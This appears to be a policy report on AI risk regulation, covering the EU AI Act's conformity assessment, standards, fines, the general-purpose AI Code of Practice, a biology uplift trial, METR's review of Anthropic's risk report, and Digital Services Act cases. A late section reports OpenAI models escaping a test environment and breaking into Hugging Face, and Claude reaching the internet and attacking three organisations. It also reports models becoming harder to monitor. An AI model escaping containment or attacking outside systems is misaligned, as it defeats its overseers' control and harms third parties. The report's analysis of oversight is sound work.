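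Compliance was uneven at the 3 April 2026 deadline. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

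Agencies can also avoid the practices by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools this way, which may well be correct if staff use them only for routine office work. Classifying hiring tools is more contentious. The OMB memorandum presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision. Yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact systems by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

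#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to private companies. It defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring and loans. Under Article 34, companies providing these systems need a risk management plan, human supervision, measures to protect users and, as far as technically possible, a way to explain results. They must also prepare and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable.

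The Korean Act has no equivalent of Annex IV's list and leaves much of the detail to a decree and guidelines. It also requires less on fundamental rights. Under Article 35, companies must try to assess the effects on people's rights before release, and public bodies must give preference to assessed products when they buy AI. This could work well for companies that sell to the government, but it gives a private lender building its own credit model little reason to do the assessment.

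A company that fails to keep the required documents can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so as of late 2026 companies were required to keep records but faced no fines for failing to do so.

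## How regulators check the assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it and its documentation must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the AI Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

### Who does the conformity assessment

A company that builds software to mark school exams does its own assessment, and no authority has to read the technical documentation before schools start using the software. The company's staff confirm that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, that the technical documentation shows the software meets the requirements, and that they developed the software as documented. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the software in the EU database.

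Other systems may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, except biometric ones | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face identification | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or specifications from the Commission; otherwise a notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

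When a biometric system that needs outside assessment will be used by police or migration authorities, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. Either assessor can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that this option remains open when the product contains high-risk AI.

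### What following a standard shows

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Unless an authority has evidence to the contrary, it must then accept that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* states that the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

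The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. An early draft failed to win enough support from national standards bodies in a consultation that closed in January 2026. It fell short on both the number of bodies in favour and the population they represent, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. On 19 October, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to the finished standard, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

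The October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers topics such as staff competence, changes to a system, suppliers and incident reports. It also has an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights, but the annex is only guidance. By following the standard, the exam software company can show that it has a sound procedure for approving new versions and handling complaints, but not that the software marks dyslexic students fairly.

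The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Germany's public consultation on *AI Risk Management* closed on 11 November 2026. EN 18286 took almost nine months to reach the Official Journal after its consultation closed. At the same speed, the risk management standard would be published there in late July or August 2027, about four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

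The final standard will probably leave the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to providers, because the draft sets no limits. One company could accept a badly wrong mark for 1 student in 200, another could accept 1 in 50, and both could follow the standard. A regulator could check whether each company had set its limit in advance and tested against it properly, but it would have to rely on the Act itself and on rights law to reject the 1 in 50 limit.

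### Whether standards bodies should decide questions about rights

Private organisations write these standards, and their drafting is mostly confidential. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. The campaigners pointed out that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. They argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI, and wanted the public to know who the experts worked for, which clients the consultants represented and what happened at meetings.

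In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It said it could not dictate technical content, but could refuse to cite a standard that did not fulfil the Act. Seven of its officials were registered as observers of the committee's work, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a national government can still formally object to it.

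The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision, in which she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she also suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public on 27 November.

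The law on disclosure is only partly settled. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), an April letter to the Commission, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

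There is a reasonable case for giving standards bodies some of this work. Their experts know what a test can measure, and a shared method is easier to check than thousands of private ones. The failed vote on EN 18286 suggests that national members do not approve drafts automatically. Because the standards are voluntary, a provider that disagrees with one can prove compliance another way.

The argument is weaker for value judgments, such as how large a difference in error rates between two groups of students is acceptable, because engineers have no special authority to make them. The Commission's review is a safeguard, but when the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. It is hard to judge whether industry has too much influence without knowing who took part. Publishing the names and minutes would take little effort,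 though some experts might speak less freely.

If the standards are late or do not adequately protect rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption. At the start of the inquiry, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would consider doing so. Common specifications would give the political choices to an institution that answers to the European Parliament, although the Commission would still need technical experts to help draft them.

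### What authorities can demand and order

After release, the main check comes from market surveillance authorities. Anyone can complain to them. For example, a parent might report that the exam software gives low marks to students who write in a regional dialect. The authority can demand the company's technical documentation and its training and testing data. Under general EU product law, it can also inspect the company without warning, or buy the software under a false identity so that the company cannot prepare a special version for the inspector.

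Source code is harder for an authority to obtain. The authority has to give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and first either exhaust the checks it can do with the data and documentation or show that they are insufficient. In the dialect case, it could probably learn more by having the software mark the same essay in dialect and in standard spelling than by reading the code.

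Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain documents they need for their work. If the documents do not show whether a system discriminated, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This allows an equality body with no AI engineers to investigate. But the only deadline for the test is "within a reasonable time", which may be too late for a student who needs a university place in September.

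If the authority finds that the software breaks the rules and poses a risk, it orders the company to correct the software, withdraw it from sale or recall it from schools. The company normally has at most 15 working days. Retraining and retesting a model can easily take longer, so schools might have to stop using the software in the meantime. If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the software in its own country. Other EU governments and the Commission then have three months to object, and if nobody does, the other countries must take similar measures.

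The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems in place of national authorities, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A school or employer that buys such a system still answers to its national authority. The Commission has drafted procedural rules for AI Office cases. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale technological risks, broadly supports the safeguards for access to case files and the rules on limitation periods, after which the Commission can no longer act on a breach. It asks for equal treatment on procedural time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection could matter for employees, who may be the only people outside management who know that a company has left a failed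 test out of its file.

#### A compliant system can still be too risky

Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system even if it meets all of the Act's requirements. The authority must first consult the relevant fundamental-rights body. If the authority finds that the system presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the company must remove that risk. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

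Suppose ten universities buy the same admissions software. It passed its tests, and each university uses it as the instructions describe. But an applicant whom the software underrates gets a low score at all ten, whereas separate admissions offices would probably have made different mistakes. An authority could require the provider to change the software or limit how universities use the score, even though nobody had broken a rule.

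This power creates uncertainty for companies, which may spend heavily on compliance and still have to change their product. Without it, though, a gap in a standard would protect every product that followed the standard, which would be worse for the people affected. The risk to companies is also limited, because an authority that finds a system compliant has no breach to fine.

#### Fines

| Breach | Maximum fine |
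|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching most provider and deployer duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000 for neglecting its tests. If proper testing cost €100,000 and the chance of a maximum fine were below one in three, a company that considered only the fine would save money by not testing. Withdrawal from the market and claims for damages may be stronger deterrents.

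The Act's list of fines does not mention Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on national law. National governments also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, which carry out many of these assessments, so a town that skips one might face no fine.

### What happened in New York City

It is too early to judge how well self-assessment works under the AI Act, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, offers some evidence from hiring. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit, including the selection-rate ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and tell candidates about the tool. However, employers themselves decide whether the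 law covers their tools.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The missing documents do not prove that employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tool did not influence decisions enough to count. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

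The law gives employers a reason to choose the narrow reading. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can keep using the tool, but publishing that result could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than unpublished ones.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent most of them to the wrong place.

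Few complaints are poor evidence of compliance here, because candidates usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. An employer that leaves out the notice makes a complaint less likely. The department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, which included handling complaints better and looking for violations more actively. Looking for violations more actively would be a substantial change, because the department had relied mainly on complaints.

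A provider that claims the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act has to register its system, so an authority can list the exempt systems and check some at random. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But a provider that decides its product is not on the Annex III list does not have to register it, so the authority would have to find that product some other way.

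### Whether outside auditors would do better

An outside auditor has less reason than the provider to want a system to pass, and can challenge choices that are hard to see in the finished file. These include "risk hacking", which means choosing whichever rating method gives the lowest risk. However, an auditor whom the provider selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose the next contract.

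The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

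The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Repeated measurements may also help less in AI audits, because a second auditor can measure smoke from the same chimney but may disagree with the first about which chatbot replies are harmful. A regulator could still use the same arrangement for error rates, which a second auditor can recalculate from the same test data.

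Outside checks can also fail when they focus on paperwork. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was assessing its quality system. The deception came to light in 2010 after a French inspection. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that, under the rules at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves. An AI auditor who read only the provider's documentation could miss a false test report in the same way.

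In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. That estimate is plausible for a document review but looks low for an audit that repeats the tests on new data. The Commission also argued for self-assessment on the practical ground that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop.

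For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in New York's audits. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and that auditors had trouble getting the applicant data they needed from employers and software vendors.

The law can require more assessments than assessors can carry out, as happened with medical devices in the EU. When stricter rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had approval to apply them, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers waited for certificates, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to prevent shortages of devices.

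To avoid a similar bottleneck for AI, the European Parliament and Council created a single application for bodies seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law. They also allowed notified bodies already working under product laws to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for regulated products begin. If some of these bodies still lack approval under the AI Act when it ends, there could be a shortage of assessors as demand rises.

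Requiring outside audits for every Annex III system now would probably create long queues and encourage superficial reviews. A better approach would be to audit systems whose errors are severe or hard to reverse first, and have authorities repeat the tests on a random sample of the rest. Random selection would give every provider a reason to keep honest records, and the results would show how often self-assessments are wrong.

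## General-purpose models and very large online platforms

A company that sells exam-marking software knows who will use it, on which essays and for what decisions, so it can collect suitable test cases and set an error limit. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less, because customers may use the same model to translate recipes, write software, screen job applicants or plan a chemistry experiment.

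A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and so no typical set of cases on which to measure an error rate. An average would also mean little, because the worst harm may come from the few users, among millions, who are looking for dangerous help. Harm can also occur before release, if the model acts on its own inside the developer's systems. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for these models, which start from what a model can do.

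### The Code of Practice step by step

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, but only providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

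The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, offers one way to comply. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, while xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only this chapter.

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it manages systemic risk. The law firm Kennedys notes that the framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market. The signatory then follows five main steps for each model.

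1. Identify the risks: the provider lists the large-scale harms the model could cause and writes scenarios for them. In one scenario, criminals use the model to break into hospital networks.
2. Analyse them: the provider studies past incidents, consults experts, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it the tools a skilled attacker would have, because a half-hearted test would make it look safer than it is.
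3. Set acceptance criteria: the provider defines measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. A lower tier might be exploiting flaws that are already public, and a higher one finding and exploiting unknown flaws without help. The provider adds a safety margin and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.
4. Mitigate: the provider might train the model to refuse attacks, filter requests or give access to vetted customers first. It must also protect the model from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards.
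5. File a model report: by the time of release, the provider sends the AI Office its test results, its mitigations and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

The reasons in the report amount to a short safety case. However, the provider sets its own limits, as it does under the draft standard on risk management.

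### The four mandatory risks, and fundamental rights

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Fundamental rights are not on this list. A provider has to consider them in the first step, along with other broader types of risk, but continues with a full analysis only if it concludes that a particular risk to rights is systemic. When the Commission presented the Code, it gave risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk, in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

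The Act's definition gives providers an argument for leaving such risks out. Suppose a model ranks applicants with foreign names lower, and 5,000 employers use tools built on it. The effect is large, but a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and the provider could argue that older, weaker models discriminate too. The four mandatory risks fit the definition more easily because they tend to grow with capability.

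If the provider's argument succeeds, the companies that build the hiring tools have to find the bias, often without access to the model's training data. Manipulation covers some threats to rights, such as a campaign to mislead voters, but not an unfair ranking that nobody intended.

### Matching effort to risk and size

The measures increase with the risk the provider finds, which the law firm BCLP describes as a tiered approach. A provider can do less for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already fully assessed. For example, it can usually skip evaluation by outside experts for a smaller version of an existing model. A provider's most capable models need more attention, and it generally has to update their reports at least every six months.

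Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler procedures and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Few will need to, because training a model above the threshold costs millions of euros.

In large companies, responsibility can get lost between departments. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore requires providers to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a manager who owns the risk of cyberattacks needs a computing budget to test for it.

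### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, but someone who wants to make a dangerous virus also needs practical skills. An uplift study can measure the danger by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

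The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

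Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

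Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.76). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

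The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The main result is compatible with AI raising the success rate to about 17%, which would be a serious increase if the task were making a weapon.

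The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance.

### What the result shows about later models

The trial is good evidence that AI models with high scores on written tests did not give novices a large advantage in laboratory work in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and how weak depends on why the novices who used AI failed.

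Some failures occurred because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Developers can fix such errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology already make fewer of them. Other failures came from a lack of manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Better text answers would help less with manual skill, though a model that could watch users' hands and correct their movements might help.

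The trial also covered only novices working alone. A trained biologist might get much more from the same model because they would recognise its mistakes. But the participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the models had no safety filters, so an ordinary user might have got less help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A provider could therefore use the result as a baseline for a new trial, but not as proof that its latest model is safe. Waiting for a trial before every release would be impractical, since this one ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. A provider could instead run quick tests on every model and repeat the laboratory trial when a model scores well above those in the last trial. Until the new results arrive, it would have to treat the uncertainty as part of the risk.

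### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speed of research matters for safety because a risk assessment goes out of date sooner if the next model arrives sooner.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

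The public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR concluded that the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

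In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's central estimate was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Anthropic had no upper bound below the threshold.

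METR also made its own estimate, using internal data and staff interviews from mid-August to late October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Brinsa.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have influenced this, as may the company's legal duty to tell investors about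 risks.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous as well as valuable, but the public has to trust the reviewers as a result.

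The reviewers' independence is therefore important. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Under the terms of access for an October review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing. If companies can veto reviews, however, the published ones may be more favourable than the rest.

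The AI Office can avoid part of this problem because, under the Code, it receives model reports with no redactions except those that national security law requires. It can therefore check commercially sensitive evidence that the public never sees.

### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first known inquiries concern two incidents from that summer. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

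According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports further questions from the Commission about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

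The Commission may soon open formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that they could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the legislature was probably thinking of planned trials rather than a model escaping from a laboratory.

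The Commission could instead argue that the companies assessed their risks badly. The Code requires signatories to cover models in development, and an escape during testing is strong evidence about the risk of losing control. This argument is more convincing if the model or a closely related one was already on sale. If it was purely a research model, the Commission would be applying a voluntary code to activity that the Act exempts.

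The AI Office also needs the capacity to check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that the AI Office has hired a group of companies and France's national testing laboratory to develop tests for cyberattack risks and assess models on request, which should provide some of this capacity.

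### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

A general-purpose model can also reach people through a social network. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has extra rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. Whether a risk is "systemic" under the DSA does not depend on how capable an AI model is.

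Platforms then have to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigations. Suppose a platform adds a photo-editing tool that users could use to make sexual images of people without their consent. Limiting the tool to paying customers would reduce the number of images but still allow the abuse, so it would not be very effective. Blocking all edits to photographs of people would be effective but would also stop harmless jokes and political satire. Blocking edits that undress or sexualise real people would target the harm while still allowing most uses. The platform would still have to test how often users got around the block.

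Whether a mitigation is proportionate depends on the platform's resources as well as users' rights, so a large company can hardly defend a weak filter by saying that a better one would be expensive. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

AI companies can now fall under both laws. In 2026 the Commission decided that ChatGPT was large enough for the DSA's extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI must therefore assess the service under the DSA and the models behind it under the AI Act.

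### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more, citing research by a campaign group.

The Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 into whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of Grok's features before introducing them, and whether it should have submitted a separate risk assessment first.

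X had published three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle, none of them assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk because it considered its existing controls adequate. Those controls could not have accounted for Grok, because X had left it out of the assessment.

Vergnolle studied how Grok and X are connected and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have covered it in its risk assessment. X could argue that Grok is a separate product, but the DSA's wording supports Vergnolle's reading because it requires platforms to assess risks from their service "and its related systems". Otherwise, a company could avoid the duty for any feature that looked dangerous by assigning it to another part of its business.

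As of early December 2026, the Commission had not decided whether X broke the law in this case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that a €120 million fine X is challenging in court concerns other matters, including its blue checkmarks. Vergnolle questions whether the EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people was the right response, when the EU could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. The ban closes a gap because it also covers tools that are not part of a very large platform. But unlike the DSA's duty to assess new features, it applies only to a harm that legislators already know about.
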